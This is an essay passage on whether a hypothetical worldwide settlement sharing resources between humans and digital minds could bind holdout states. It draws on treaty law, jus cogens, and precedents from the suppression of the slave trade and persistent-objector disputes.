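# Binding States and Communities That Reject a Global Settlement with Digital Minds

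## What a settlement would ask of states, and who might refuse

A digital mind is a mind that runs on computer hardware and that may be conscious, or may have interests that count morally for some other reason. If such minds come to exist in large numbers, humans will have to decide how to share resources with them. They could do so through a settlement, a worldwide agreement that divides resources between humans and digital minds and sets rules for both. No such agreement exists, and no states are negotiating one. Any attempt to reach one would have to deal with the states and communities that would refuse it, because under international law a treaty by default binds only the states that accept it. States have long argued over whether a large majority can bind the rest anyway, and whether a state that joins can later leave. These disputes have concerned the slave trade, apartheid, Antarctica,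 the deep seabed and nuclear weapons.

### Why anyone would propose a division

Much of the thinking behind a division comes from Shulman and Bostrom (2020), two researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* argues that digital minds could become super-beneficiaries, beings that gain far more well-being from a given amount of resources than a human does. It lists nine ways this could happen. The simplest is copying, since anyone with enough hardware can duplicate a program. A small population of digital minds could therefore outgrow humanity within a fraction of a human lifetime. Digital minds may also need less energy than humans. In one of the paper's illustrations, the energy that sustains one human for a month could sustain ten digital minds for a year. Faster hardware could let a mind experience thousands of years in one calendar year, and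 an engineer could leave out the boredom and satiety that limit human pleasure. Some of the other routes depend on a particular theory of well-being. For example, a mind whose strongest desire is that at least fourteen stars exist is extremely well off if well-being consists in satisfied preferences, but perhaps not otherwise.

A simple utilitarian would conclude that humans should hand over everything to digital minds. Most people are not simple utilitarians, but Shulman and Bostrom point out that ordinary principles also cause problems for humans. If every person and every digital mind received the same universal basic income, the payment would shrink as the digital population grew, falling towards what a digital mind needs to survive, which is less than a human needs. Under one person, one vote, the digital majority would soon control the tax system and property law.

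Shulman and Bostrom then compare three policies. Policy A gives all resources to humans, Policy B gives all of them to super-beneficiaries, and Policy C gives 99.99% to super-beneficiaries and 0.01% to humans. Someone who wants only to maximise total well-being prefers B, but should think C about 99.99% as good. Someone with ordinary human loyalties prefers A, but Shulman and Bostrom suggest that C may be at least 90% as desirable even for that person, because they expect digital minds to create so much wealth. If total wealth grew a millionfold (a figure only for illustration), 0.01% of it would be a hundred times everything humanity has now. Both camps therefore have reason to give up some chance of their favourite outcome in exchange for a better chance of C.

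The 90% figure is a guess, and it counts only what humans would get to enjoy. A government that cares about rank or the power to defend itself would rate C much lower, since anyone who owned only 0.01% of everything could not defend it. Shulman and Bostrom concede that describing a good division is easier than achieving an arrangement in which neither side later tramples the other.

Bostrom and Shulman later suggested a much larger human share. *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* (2023) lists three minimum levels for humanity, with a weaker case for each than for the one before: everybody should have access to a fantastically good life; everybody should have at least one quadrillionth of the resources in the accessible universe; and existing humanity should control a significant fraction, "e.g. 10%", of accessible natural resources and wealth. For eight billion people, a quadrillionth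 each comes to 0.0008% of the total. The human shares the pair have proposed therefore vary more than ten-thousandfold, from 0.0008% to 10%. They offer all of them tentatively, so a state could reject any particular number without denying an established fact.

If a settlement covered only part of the world, digital minds could still be mistreated elsewhere, and one large state outside it could undo much of what its members had agreed. Bostrom and Shulman note that somebody could create, imprison and mistreat digital minds inside a private computer without anyone outside knowing, and they conclude that society must be able to govern what happens on any hardware capable of housing such minds. They also expect most future resources to lie in space, where a society that got there first could outgrow the others until they were powerless against it.

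### An invented settlement and four holdouts

The example settlement is hypothetical, and no government or scholar has drafted it. Its only purpose is to provide specific terms to which the historical cases can be applied. It has four clauses.

1. A ban, everywhere, on cruelty to conscious digital minds and on forced labour by them.
2. A division of resources beyond Earth: 90% to digital minds and 10% to humans.
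3. Limits on the copying of minds.
4. A payment by each state of a share of its output into a common fund.

Three of the clauses have clear precedents. Bostrom and Shulman hold that if an AI can give informed consent, nobody should put it to work without that consent, which is close to clause 1. They add that consent is a poor safeguard by itself, because a developer can engineer it and because one unusually compliant mind can copy itself into an exploited underclass. Clause 2 borrows their 10% but applies it only to space, so it does not affect existing property on Earth. Clause 3 resembles a thought experiment in the earlier paper, which argues that if people could make a baby every few minutes by pouring garden debris into a reactor, societies would soon restrict reproduction. Parents might have to post a bond for each child's upkeep or apply for a permit under a quota, and someone who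 duplicated themselves might have to share one vote with the copies. Clause 4 has no close model in either paper. It is included because most ambitious treaties cost money, and states often refuse to pay for principles they are willing to tolerate.

Of the 193 members of the United Nations, 150 join and 43 stay out. Four holdouts matter most. The *permanent member* is one of the five states with a veto in the UN Security Council, and it never joins. The *objector* is a middle-sized state that has openly and consistently opposed the settlement since the first draft. The *leaver* is one of the 150, but wants to withdraw some years after joining. The *community* lives inside one of the 150 and rejects what its government signed.

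### Why refusal is likely

Experts disagree about whether digital minds will exist and what their lives would be like. Caviola and Saad (2025), in *Futures with Digital Minds*, surveyed 67 people in February and March 2025. They included 18 researchers on digital minds, 18 specialists in AI research and policy, 7 professional forecasters and 20 philosophers, cognitive scientists and other academics; the other 4 claimed no specific expertise. Caviola and Saad defined a digital mind as a computer system capable of subjective experience, and told respondents to count only systems whose capacity for welfare was at least roughly that of a human. The median estimates were a 90% chance that such minds are possible in principle and a 73% chance that somebody will eventually create one. For creation by a given date, the medians were 20% by 2030, 40% by 2040, 50% by 2050 and 65% by 2100.

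For most questions about society, respondents had to assume that the first digital mind would be a machine-learning system created by 2040, and then describe the world ten years after its creation.

| Ten years after the first digital mind | Median answer | Mean answer |
|---|---|---|
| Share of citizens who believe digital minds exist | 60% | 62.5% |
| Share who think they should have basic protection from harm | 50% | 51.7% |
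| Share who think they should have civil rights as well | 30% | 32.3% |
| Share of digital welfare found in super-beneficiaries | 7.5% | 23.1% |

If these guesses are roughly right, a democratic government might be able to pass clause 1 but lose an election over clause 2. The row on super-beneficiaries need not weaken the case for giving digital minds 90% of anything. Caviola and Saad asked there about individual minds with more than 1,000 times a human's capacity for welfare, while copying and cheap upkeep matter because they increase the number of minds. Respondents were much bolder about numbers, and their median estimate was that digital minds would together match the welfare capacity of a billion humans within five years of the first one.

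Respondents also disagreed about whether these lives would be good. On a seven-point scale from strongly negative to strongly positive, the median answer was 5, just above neutral, and about a fifth of those who answered expected total welfare to be negative. Two well-meaning governments could therefore take opposite sides on Clause 3, which limits copying. Those limits would prevent suffering on an enormous scale if most digital lives are miserable, but would keep a great many good lives from existing if most are happy.

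Caviola and Saad warn that they recruited largely through networks of people already interested in the subject, so their sample probably over-represents people who find digital minds likely or important. Governments will presumably be more sceptical than this group, which makes a settlement less likely.

Some legislatures have already rejected legal personhood for AI, meaning the capacity to hold legal rights and duties. AI Frontiers' *It’s Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* lists four American states with laws against it: Idaho, North Dakota, Utah and Tennessee. Tennessee's law, the newest, passed the Senate 26 to 6 and the House 93 to 2, according to AI Law Wiki's *News State AI Legislation Week April 24 2026* (2026). *Can AI be conscious in Ohio*, a summary of a longer study of such bills, counts twelve states where legislators have introduced them since 2022. In September 2026, Kentucky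 representative Adrielle Camuel announced a bill to confirm that AI is not a person and cannot serve as a shield from criminal liability, as James (2026) reported in *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'*.

Delaware may give AI systems some of the powers that other states are ruling out. Quinn (2026), in *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test*, described a draft law under which AI agents could legally manage a new kind of company, at first in state-supervised trials. The draft concerns business convenience and has nothing to do with whether the agents are conscious. As of November 2026, nobody had introduced it in the legislature.

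The American state bans are limited evidence of who would refuse a settlement, because only the federal government can sign or refuse treaties. Many of the legislators were also hardly thinking about conscious machines. The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026) traced the wording of the Washington, South Carolina and Missouri bills to definitions in Utah's law. Washington's sponsor brought his bill after voters in one city gave legal rights to a river, and the bill excludes AI alongside atmospheric gases, astronomical objects and the weather. Other sponsors gave reasons that no discovery about AI would change. Ohio's sponsor said he was confident that AI would never have inner experience because humans bear God's image. None of the laws or bills expires after a set period or provides for scientific review.

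A ban on personhood and a denial of consciousness would also conflict with different parts of the example settlement. A state can protect animals from cruelty without making them persons, so a state with Utah's law could still carry out clause 1. It would have trouble with clause 2, because digital minds that cannot own property cannot receive a 90% share. The Ohio bill goes further and would deny that any AI system is conscious. A country with such a law could sign the settlement and ban cruelty to conscious digital minds, but the ban would not protect any AI system.

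In *The Rights Monster*, Hoel and Aguirre (2026) make a secular case that a government could use to refuse a settlement. They argue that rights like those of humans require a unified consciousness that lasts over time, that today's neural networks are probably not conscious, and that any consciousness they did have would be the wrong kind. They also argue that granting AI almost any right would start a slide that ends with humans disempowered, and they recommend building systems with as little capacity for consciousness as possible. This would give a refusing state a rival policy to propose, since without digital minds there would be nobody to share with. But the policy works only if everyone follows it, because once other countries have created conscious minds, a state that created none still has to decide how to treat them.

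### The rule that treaties bind only those who consent

If 150 states sign the example settlement, the other 43 have no obligations under it. Under Article 34 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, the 1969 agreement on how states make, interpret and end treaties, a treaty creates neither obligations nor rights for a non-party "without its consent". Article 35 allows a treaty to place a duty on a non-party only if the parties intend this and the non-party expressly accepts the duty in writing. Under Article 36, the parties may presume that a non-party accepts a right until it indicates otherwise, but a state that uses the right must meet the conditions attached to it. Under Article 37, an accepted duty can normally be changed or cancelled only if the parties and the non-party agree, and the parties cannot take back a right they meant to be irrevocable.

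Schweisfurth (1985), in *International Treaties and Third States*, reads all this as one principle applied several times. In his account, a side agreement with the parties binds the outsider, never the treaty itself. The objector, for example, could accept clause 1 in writing and reject the rest. It would then owe digital minds decent treatment but owe nothing to the common fund. Under Article 36, the 150 could also offer non-parties a portion of the human tenth in space on condition that they observe the limits on copying, and a state that took the portion would be bound by the condition.

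A treaty's importance is a good reason for states to join it, but it does not put a state under an obligation that it never accepted. Some Soviet lawyers argued that the Test Ban Treaty of 1963 and the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 bound outsiders, because world peace depended on the treaties and a few outsiders could defeat their purpose. Schweisfurth granted both points as matters of policy but rejected the conclusion. Supporters of a settlement with digital minds will be tempted to make the same argument, which fails in treaty law for the same reason.

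### How custom forms

A non-party can also acquire a duty through custom, which is unwritten international law. Custom forms when states generally follow a practice and accept that the law requires it. Both parts are necessary. Governments routinely roll out red carpets for visiting presidents, for example, but this isn't custom because they don't think the law requires it. Article 38 of the Vienna Convention allows for a treaty rule to become custom, which can then bind states that never joined the treaty.

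In the North Sea Continental Shelf cases of 1969, the International Court of Justice considered when a treaty rule can bind a state that has not ratified the treaty. Denmark and the Netherlands wanted to hold West Germany to a method of drawing seabed boundaries set out in a 1958 convention, which West Germany had signed but never ratified. The Court accepted that a treaty rule could become customary law, even fairly quickly, if participation in the treaty was very widespread and representative and included the states whose interests the rule specially affected. It found that the boundary rule had not met this test and so did not bind West Germany.

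Lawyers have long disputed whether general acceptance of a rule is enough to bind a state that has never accepted it. Schweisfurth thought it was not, because binding such a state through custom would evade Article 34 by giving the same rule a different name. The more common view today is that general acceptance binds states that stayed silent, but not a persistent objector, meaning a state that opposed the rule openly and consistently while it was forming. There is no such exception for jus cogens, the small class of rules that no state may contract out of.

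The 150 states in the settlement are a good start, at 78% of UN membership, but the problem is which states are missing. Caviola and Saad's respondents expected digital minds to come mainly from the United States and China, with median shares of 40% and 30%. Both are permanent members of the Security Council. If either is the permanent member outside the settlement, a state specially affected by every clause has not joined, and on the Court's reasoning that counts heavily against any claim that the clauses have become customary law. Some clauses are also better suited to becoming custom than others. States outside the settlement could stop mistreating digital minds because they came to believe that the law required it, but it is hard to picture them paying, out of the same belief, into a fund they had no part in setting up.

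### Law, force and legitimacy

A state or community that rejects the settlement raises three questions: whether the law binds it, whether anyone can make it comply, and whether binding it would be legitimate, in the sense that the majority has a moral right to make rules for it. The answers can differ, though people often treat these as one question.

A treaty can put pressure on outsiders without placing them under any duty. Schweisfurth's example is the International Coffee Agreement of 1983, whose members had to limit imports from non-member countries whenever export quotas were in force. Non-members had no obligation to sell less coffee, but they had fewer buyers. The 150 could similarly refuse to buy computing services from any country that permits forced digital labour. The objector might then comply with clause 1 without being bound by it, but whether the 150 were justified in pressuring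 it would still be an open question.

The permanent member poses the opposite difficulty, because the law might bind it but nobody could make it comply. If the ban on cruelty became customary law that bound it, and the duty was owed to all states (an *erga omnes* obligation), any of them could complain of a breach. The Security Council can order measures against threats to the peace under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, but the permanent member can veto them.

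The state that leaves consented to the settlement once, so the dispute is about how long that consent binds it, whereas the community never consented at all. Its government can apply the settlement to it through ordinary national law and enforce it with police, but that doesn't show that the 150 governments had the right to decide for the community.

Digital minds have not consented either, and their consent would be questionable evidence for the settlement because they could be designed to give it. Shulman and Bostrom discuss creating minds that endorse the privileges humans keep for themselves, and ask whether engineering agreement this way is objectionable. So a holdout that isn't hostile to digital minds might still refuse because it thinks the 150 set the terms for both sides.

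## How the ban on the slave trade came to bind states that rejected it

In 1807 Britain banned its subjects from trading in slaves, and for the next sixty years it tried to make other countries stop too. Today no government claims a right to trade in slaves, and such a claim would have no legal standing. The ban is a strong precedent for making clause 1 of the example settlement (the ban on cruelty to digital minds and on forced labour by them) bind the whole world. One country adopted a moral rule, most of its rivals resisted, and the rule now binds all of them whether they agree or not. But British and American judges held early in the campaign that nobody could impose the rule on a state that had not accepted it, and Britain spent the following decades buying or extorting other states' consent. The doctrine that makes a state's refusal legally irrelevant came only in the twentieth century.

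### Two slave ships in court

During the wars with Napoleon, Britain, like any country at war, had the right to stop and search foreign merchant ships. Its navy used that right against slave ships, and the British courts that ruled on captured ships confiscated many of them. Martinez (2008), in *Antislavery Courts and the Dawn of International Human Rights Law*, calculates that these courts tried a fifth of the known slaving voyages of 1814. They relied on the case of the *Amedie*, an American slave ship that Britain confiscated in 1810. Under that ruling, because Britain now considered the trade unjust, an owner could recover his captives only by proving that his own country's law let him trade in them, which American law did not. In a later case, the court returned a Swedish ship and its captives to the owner because Swedish law allowed the trade.

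The right of search lapsed when peace came. *Le Louis*, a case in the High Court of Admiralty, concerned a French brig that left Martinique in January 1816 to buy slaves in West Africa. A British cutter caught it in March, after a fight in which the French crew killed eight men and wounded twelve. The British court in Sierra Leone confiscated the brig, and its owner appealed to London. The Crown's lawyers argued that France had promised by treaty in 1815 to abolish the trade, that the court should presume France had kept its word, and that a man whose crew had killed to protect a slaving voyage had no right to ask a court for help.

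The judge, Sir William Scott, gave the ship back in December 1817. He held that in peacetime a navy could search foreign ships only if they were pirates or if a treaty allowed it. Slave traders were not pirates, he reasoned, because pirates attack everybody, and France had refused to give Britain a right of search by treaty. He also held that the slave trade did not violate the law of nations, because a court had to find that law in the long practice of states and not in its own view of morality. Scott warned that a good cause does not entitle a country to claim "rights that do not belong to her" (quoted in Helfman 2006, *The Court of Vice Admiralty at Sierra Leone*).

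Accounts differ on whether Scott thought French law already banned the trade. Martinez writes that he did, while the American judge John Marshall, summarising the case eight years later, wrote that Scott had found no proof of a ban. Scott would have returned the brig either way, because enforcing French law was up to France. The same reasoning would limit what the 150 members of the example settlement could do to one another, as well as to outsiders. A state's promise to stop mistreating digital minds does not by itself entitle other states to inspect its data centres.

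As Chief Justice of the United States, Marshall faced the question in *The Antelope* (1825). A privateer manned largely by Americans had robbed American, Portuguese and Spanish slave ships off Africa and put the captives aboard a Spanish ship, the *Antelope*. An American revenue cutter brought it into Savannah with more than 280 Africans on board. Spain and Portugal claimed them as property, and the United States argued for their freedom. About a third of the captives died. Nobody could tell which survivors had come from the American ship, so the lower court ordered officials to pick sixteen by lot as the American share and divided the others between the Spanish and Portuguese claimants.

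In the judgment, published on Justia, Marshall granted that the trade was contrary to the law of nature, because everyone has a natural right to the fruits of their own labour. But he held that a judge had to apply the law of nations, which was determined by general usage, and Europe and America had carried on the trade for nearly two centuries without censure. Because all nations were equal ("Russia and Geneva have equal rights"), none could make rules for another, and a state could lose a right that all states shared only by consenting to give it up. The justices split evenly on whether to return any of the captives, so the lower court's order stood on that point, although claimants still had to prove their title to particular people.

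If Marshall's rule were still the law, the objector could go on exploiting digital minds even if every other state had renounced the practice. It would not have to object, because under *The Antelope* the trade stayed lawful for any state that had not forbidden it. Marshall also judged general assent by what states had done, so the captives on the ship had no say in whether the law allowed their sale. The United States represented them as a sort of guardian, and digital minds would probably also depend on a government or an advocate.

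### Buying consent, then forcing it

British ministers had anticipated the problem. At the Congress of Vienna in February 1815, they had persuaded the European powers to condemn the trade, but the declaration was not binding and set no deadline. Britain needed a treaty with each slaving state that granted a mutual right of search. It also wanted courts with judges from both countries, and the power to condemn ships that had shackles and slave decks but no captives on board yet. The table draws on Martinez, Helfman, and Kaufmann and Pape's *Explaining Costly International Moral Action* (1999).

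| State | What Britain offered or did | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Portugal | Paid £300,000 and cancelled the rest of a £600,000 loan (1815); authorised its navy to search Portuguese ships without permission (1839) | Ban north of the equator only (1815); a treaty that satisfied Britain (1842) |
| Spain | Offered a loan of 10 million Spanish dollars (1814); paid £400,000 under a treaty of 1817 | Refused the loan; made the trade illegal from May 1820 |
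| France | Offered cash or a West Indian island (1814) | Refused; agreed to mutual search in 1831; the two countries suspended the agreement in 1845 |
| United States | Claimed a right to check suspicious ships under the American flag (1841), then backed down | Agreed to mutual search in 1862 |
| Brazil | Passed an Act to seize Brazilian slavers (1845); attacked ships in Brazilian harbours (1850) | Passed and enforced its own ban from 1850 |

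The mixed courts operated from 1819 to 1871 in ports such as Freetown and Havana. Martinez counts more than 600 cases and almost 80,000 people freed, and she considers these the first international human rights courts. In their busiest years they may have dealt with one in every five or six ships in the transatlantic trade. *International Criminal Law and Legal Memories of Abolition*, which examines four cases from Sierra Leone, is more critical. It argues that the courts could free captives only if the navy had searched and seized the ship lawfully, not on the grounds that human beings had a right to freedom. A mistake by a British captain could therefore send people back into slavery. A court that enforced clause 1 between states could easily end up treating digital minds the same way, as evidence in a dispute about jurisdiction rather than as holders of rights.

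For decades the treaties barely reduced the trade. Kaufmann and Pape estimate that slavers shipped an average of 525,000 people across the Atlantic per decade between 1811 and 1850. Slavers avoided searches by switching to the flag of a country that had not agreed to them, often the United States. A company that ran digital minds could avoid the settlement in a similar way, and much more easily, by moving its software to servers in one of the 43 states outside it.

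Britain went furthest with Brazil. It made a treaty against the slave trade a condition of recognising Brazil's independence. That treaty, the *Treaty with Brazil for suppressing the slave trade*, was signed in 1826 and provided that slaving by Brazilians would count as piracy three years after ratification. By 1845 the provisions for searching and trying Brazilian ships had expired. Parliament responded with the Aberdeen Act, named after the foreign secretary, which allowed British courts to try Brazilian slavers without a Brazilian judge. The government argued that the piracy clause was still in force, so it was only using its treaty rights. Brazil could reply that it had promised to treat its own subjects as pirates, not to hand them over to British courts. *The aftermath of the Aberdeen Act* (2010) describes Aberdeen as concerned for "at least the façade of legality". Some British politicians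 doubted that the policy was legal. In 1849 one member told the Commons that Britain was suppressing the trade "by means not sanctioned by international law", according to Hansard, the record of parliamentary debates.

In June 1850 British warships entered Brazilian harbours, burned slave ships and depots, and sent men inland in pursuit. Brazil passed its own law against the trade that September. The Aberdeen Act helped to spur that law, according to Marginal Revolution's *The British War on Slavery* (2025), though the Act's effect is hard to separate from that of the raids.

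Almost every state that gave up the trade had consented in some form, but stronger states consented more freely. Britain forced Portugal and Brazil to give in, but it backed down when the United States and France objected. The United States refused to let Britain search ships flying the American flag until the middle of its civil war. If the same pattern held, the 150 members might coerce the objector but would fail to coerce the permanent member.

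The 150 would also have less legal room than Britain did. The UN Charter forbids the use of force except in self-defence or with the Security Council's authority, and Article 52 of the Vienna Convention voids a treaty that a state signs because of an unlawful threat or use of force. Paying states to agree is still legal, so the 150 could do now what Britain did with Spain and Portugal.

### What it cost Britain

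Kaufmann and Pape call the campaign the most expensive international moral effort in modern history. They express eight kinds of loss as shares of British national income, averaged over 1808–67. The largest are the loss of the slave trade, including supplies to traders (0.55%), and reduced exports to the British West Indies (0.54%). The others are higher sugar prices (0.24%), lost business carrying sugar (0.23%), reduced exports to West Africa (0.17%), compensation to slave owners (0.09%), lost customs revenue (0.08%), and spending on the navy, diplomats and courts (0.05%). The published total is 1.78% a year, although the eight figures add up to 1.95%. About 5,000 British people also died, most of them from disease.

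More than a quarter of the headline figure is income that Britain gave up by no longer trading in slaves, and it is odd to count the proceeds of a crime as a sacrifice. The estimate also depends on guessing how British trade would have grown without abolition. And it combines the cost of making other countries stop with the much larger cost of Britain stopping first. Making other countries stop cost only a small share of Britain's income, although Martinez notes that the effort occupied between a sixth and a quarter of the navy's ships at its height in the 1840s.

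The larger cost, business lost to competitors, is also the more worrying one for a settlement with digital minds. In the 35 years after 1807, sugar production fell by nearly 25% in the British West Indies and rose by more than 210% in competing slave economies. Members that gave up forced digital labour would lose business to holdouts in much the same way, and the gap might open faster because copying a program doesn't require clearing land or building ships.

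Kaufmann and Pape attribute Britain's long persistence mostly to domestic politics. Protestants outside the Church of England saw slavery as one of several national sins, and after 1832 they made up about a fifth of the electorate. Elections were close, so governments found it safer to go along with them. Marginal Revolution reports a study by Gwee and Tan of parliamentary votes on ending the naval patrols, which found that principled opposition to the slave trade explained support for the patrols better than anything else did. Kaufmann and Pape also suggest that shared effort can weaken resolve, because each country starts asking whether it is contributing more than its share. That counts against relying on clause 4's common fund, and it would make one determined state with a strong protest movement at home more useful to digital minds than 150 lukewarm signatories. Kaufmann and Pape admit,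 though, that this is only one case.

### Rules that no state can opt out of

The ban on slavery is now a peremptory norm, or *jus cogens*, a kind of rule that Scott and Marshall did not recognise. A peremptory norm is a rule of general international law that states cannot set aside by agreement. States can set aside most other rules by treaty. Custom gives a coastal state control over fishing near its shores, for instance, but two neighbours can agree by treaty to open their waters to each other's boats. A treaty between two states to supply each other with slaves would be void.

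Under Article 53 of the 1969 Vienna Convention, a treaty is void if it conflicts with a peremptory norm at the time states conclude it. The article defines a peremptory norm as one "accepted and recognized by the international community of States as a whole" as a norm that states cannot derogate from, or opt out of by agreement, and that only a later norm of the same kind can change. Under Article 64, if a new peremptory norm emerges, any existing treaty that conflicts with it becomes void and terminates, even if the treaty was lawful when states signed it decades earlier.

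Neither article lists any norms or explains how to recognise one. The International Law Commission, a body of legal experts that the UN General Assembly elects to study and codify international law, worked on the question from 2014 to 2022 and produced 23 conclusions and an annex. Park (2022), who chaired the drafting committee, explained the drafting in *Peremptory Norms of General International Law (Jus Cogens)*.

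The test has two parts. First, the rule must already be a norm of general international law. Custom is the most common basis, though the Commission also allows for treaty provisions and general principles of law. Second, the international community of states as a whole must accept and recognise that nobody may derogate from the rule. Each part needs its own evidence, because a government can believe that a rule is law while thinking that states may contract out of it. Its support then counts towards the first part but not the second. Evidence can include treaties, constitutions, court decisions, public statements and votes on resolutions. The views of campaigners, companies or scientists may give context, but they do not count as acceptance by the community of states.

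In the Commission's 2022 text, "as a whole" means acceptance by "a very large and representative majority of States", not by every State. The text sets no percentage. The Commission had earlier proposed only a very large majority, and added "representative" so that support would have to come from different regions and legal systems.

Once a norm passes the test, it binds even states that objected from the beginning. Peremptory norms create duties *erga omnes*, owed to the international community as a whole, so a state that has suffered no harm may still invoke another state's responsibility for a breach. All states must cooperate through lawful means to end a serious breach, and must not recognise the resulting situation as lawful or help to maintain it. In principle, even the Security Council cannot override such a norm.

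The annex names eight norms:

- the prohibition of aggression
- the prohibition of genocide
- the prohibition of crimes against humanity
- the basic rules of international humanitarian law
- the prohibition of racial discrimination and apartheid
- the prohibition of slavery
- the prohibition of torture
- the right of self-determination

According to the International Law Commission's *Peremptory norms of general international law (Jus cogens)*, the annex is a non-exhaustive list of norms that the Commission had called peremptory in earlier work. The Commission did not compile it by applying its own test to each norm. That casts little doubt on the ban on slavery, which nobody disputes, but it leaves anyone who later claims that another norm is peremptory without a worked example of how a norm qualifies.

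### What governments made of it

States debated the conclusions in the General Assembly's legal committee in October 2022. According to the United Nations' *Sixth Committee Speakers Tackle Identification, Application of Peremptory Norms-Jus Cogens Concept*, the British delegate argued that a state's persistent objections to a custom while it is forming are relevant to deciding whether the international community has accepted it as peremptory. Cyprus replied in effect that persistent objection has no place in the law of peremptory norms, because they rank above other rules. The two positions are closer than they sound, because an objector may be unable to escape a peremptory norm that already exists and still help to stop a new one from forming. The weight of its objection would depend on how many other states share it and, in practice, on how powerful they are.

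States also complained about the list. Viet Nam said that the Commission's job was to set criteria, not to identify norms, but it also proposed additions. Cameroon had reservations about some entries. Portugal thought the Commission should have been more ambitious and wanted it to include an environmental norm.

Armenia's representative objected that the norms on the list would never have passed the Commission's test when they first emerged, because their recognition rested on moral law and not on state practice. The history of the slave trade partly supports this. In 1825 Marshall applied something like the Commission's method, found two centuries of general practice, and concluded that the trade was legal. But Armenia's argument better explains why people campaigned against the trade than how the law changed. Marshall acknowledged moral law too, but it did not change his conclusion. The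 trade became illegal for one country after another as governments signed treaties and passed statutes, both of which count under the Commission's test.

The General Assembly has been cautious with the text. The Commission had recommended that the Assembly take note of the conclusions, annex them to a resolution and commend them to states. In December 2022 the Assembly postponed its discussion to a later session. The UN General Assembly's *Peremptory norms of general international law (jus cogens)* (2023), a draft resolution from November 2023, welcomed the end of the Commission's work and took note of the conclusions, but did not annex them or commend them to states. It also acknowledged that governments disagreed, by taking note of their "range of comments and observations". The conclusions are not a treaty. Lawyers will cite them because the Vienna Convention is brief, but a holdout will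 be able to say that states never endorsed them.

### Do the bans on slavery and torture already cover digital minds?

If the existing bans on slavery and torture covered digital minds, clause 1 would already bind the objector and the permanent member without their signatures. The wording of the treaties makes that reading difficult. The Slavery Convention of 1926 defines slavery as the status or condition of a *person* over whom someone exercises any of the powers of ownership. The 1984 Convention against Torture covers severe physical or mental pain or suffering intentionally inflicted on a *person* for purposes such as punishment or extracting information, with the involvement or acquiescence of a public official. A company that ran a suffering mind on a private server out of carelessness or to save money would fall outside the definition of torture even if the victim were human.

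A supporter could answer that "person" is a flexible word, and that slave traders also excluded whole classes of beings from it. In *The Antelope*, the lawyers for the United States argued that people are generally free while goods are always property, so someone who claimed to own people had to bring better proof than possession. This argument is harder to make for digital minds because everyone already treats software as goods, and several American states have passed laws to keep it that way.

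The ban on slavery is peremptory because states as a whole accept that nobody may enslave human beings. They have expressed no view on conscious software, so a court that read digital minds into the ban would be attributing to governments a commitment that most of them have never considered. The extension might also prohibit too much. The 1926 definition of slavery depends on ownership, not cruelty, so if digital minds counted as persons, a laboratory that owned one would be holding a slave however kindly it treated the mind. Clause 1 doesn't go that far, which is presumably why some of the 150 signed it.

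A new norm would therefore have to form. The ban would first have to become custom, and states would then have to accept that no treaty could permit the mistreatment. The 150 members might well count as a very large majority, but they would hardly be a representative one if most of the 43 non-members came from one region, or if the non-members included the countries where most digital minds run. The objector has also protested since the first draft, which on the British view is evidence against the norm.

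If the norm did form, the objector would have to obey it, and the leaver could not escape it by withdrawing from the settlement, because the duty would no longer depend on the treaty. But the 150 members would still have no right to send inspectors or soldiers into another country. Scott's distinction between a wrong and a foreign navy's right to stop it still holds now that international law recognises *jus cogens*. A data centre on the holdout's own territory would also be harder to reach than *Le Louis*, which was on the open sea. The members could complain, refuse to recognise or assist the practice, and cooperate against it by lawful means such as trade restrictions.

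### A court that moved faster

A recent advisory opinion suggests that a new norm might not have to wait for all this. In July 2025 the Inter-American Court of Human Rights, which serves a group of Latin American and Caribbean states, published an opinion requested by Chile and Colombia on the climate emergency. By a narrow majority, the Court declared that a peremptory norm prohibits human conduct that may irreversibly damage the ecosystem on which life depends. It reasoned largely that the rights the law already protects absolutely would be ineffective on a planet that could no longer support life, so the law must protect the conditions for those rights just as strictly.

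Dissenting judges and outside critics objected that this skipped the second part of the test. They said the Court had given good reasons for wanting such a norm but had not shown that states as a whole accept it as one from which nobody may derogate. The record from 2022 supports them. Portugal regretted that the Commission's list did not include an environmental norm, so it did not think the Commission had recognised one. The International Court of Justice, in its own climate opinion about three weeks after the Inter-American one, found duties owed to all states but did not declare any of them peremptory.

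The opinion has some value as evidence. The Commission accepts the decisions of international courts as a secondary means of identifying peremptory norms, and Park's account of the conclusions lists the Inter-American Court among the tribunals whose case law has dealt with them. Other courts may follow the opinion and governments may come to accept it, but for now the court has gone further than states have.

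A court could build a norm for digital minds in the same way. It could argue that torture is banned because severe suffering is terrible for whoever undergoes it, so a ban that covers only biological brains fails in its purpose. As moral reasoning, this is at least as good as the climate argument. It is weaker in one respect, because many governments will doubt that the software is suffering, while nobody doubts that ecosystems exist. An objecting state would reject the ruling, and under the current test it would have the better legal argument.

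### Why a 90% share is a different kind of rule

None of the norms on the Commission's list allocates resources by percentage. Seven of the eight are prohibitions or rules of conduct, and a state can comply with most of them by refraining from certain acts. The eighth, self-determination, includes a people's claim to its own natural resources, which if anything counts against outsiders fixing its share. Clause 2 would need an institution to measure the resources in space, decide what belongs to whom and correct mistakes. The payments in clause 4 would need one too.

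Permanence is another obstacle. States can change a peremptory norm only by forming another one, so a 90/10 division with that status would be nearly impossible to revise if digital minds turned out to be rarer, happier or cheaper to run than expected. Even Bostrom and Shulman's suggestions for the human share vary widely. It is hard to imagine a very large and representative majority of states agreeing that any one number can never be renegotiated, and without that agreement clause 2 binds only the states that sign it.

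Article 64 could even work against the settlement. The settlement's first clause forbids forced labour by digital minds but does not forbid owning them. If states later accepted a peremptory ban on ownership, any term of the settlement that relied on ownership would become void for all 150 members, including those that joined only because ownership was allowed.

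## Norway, South Africa and the right to object to a forming custom

Clause 2 of the example settlement (the division of space resources) and clause 4 (the payments) could realistically become ordinary custom at most, and ordinary custom does not bind a persistent objector. The usual examples are Norway, which succeeded as a persistent objector, and South Africa, which failed after defending apartheid against almost every other government.

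### Norway's fjords

Britain and Norway agreed that Norwegian waters extended four sea miles from the coast but disagreed about where to measure from. The mainland shore in dispute is more than 1,500 kilometres long, not counting the fjords, one of which runs 75 sea miles inland. Norway estimated that 120,000 islands, islets and rocks lie off its coast. In 1935 it decreed that it would measure its waters from straight lines joining the outermost points. After Norway arrested British trawlers inside the new limits, Britain went to the International Court of Justice. It argued, among other things, that a state could draw a straight line across the mouth of a bay only if the line was no longer than ten sea miles.

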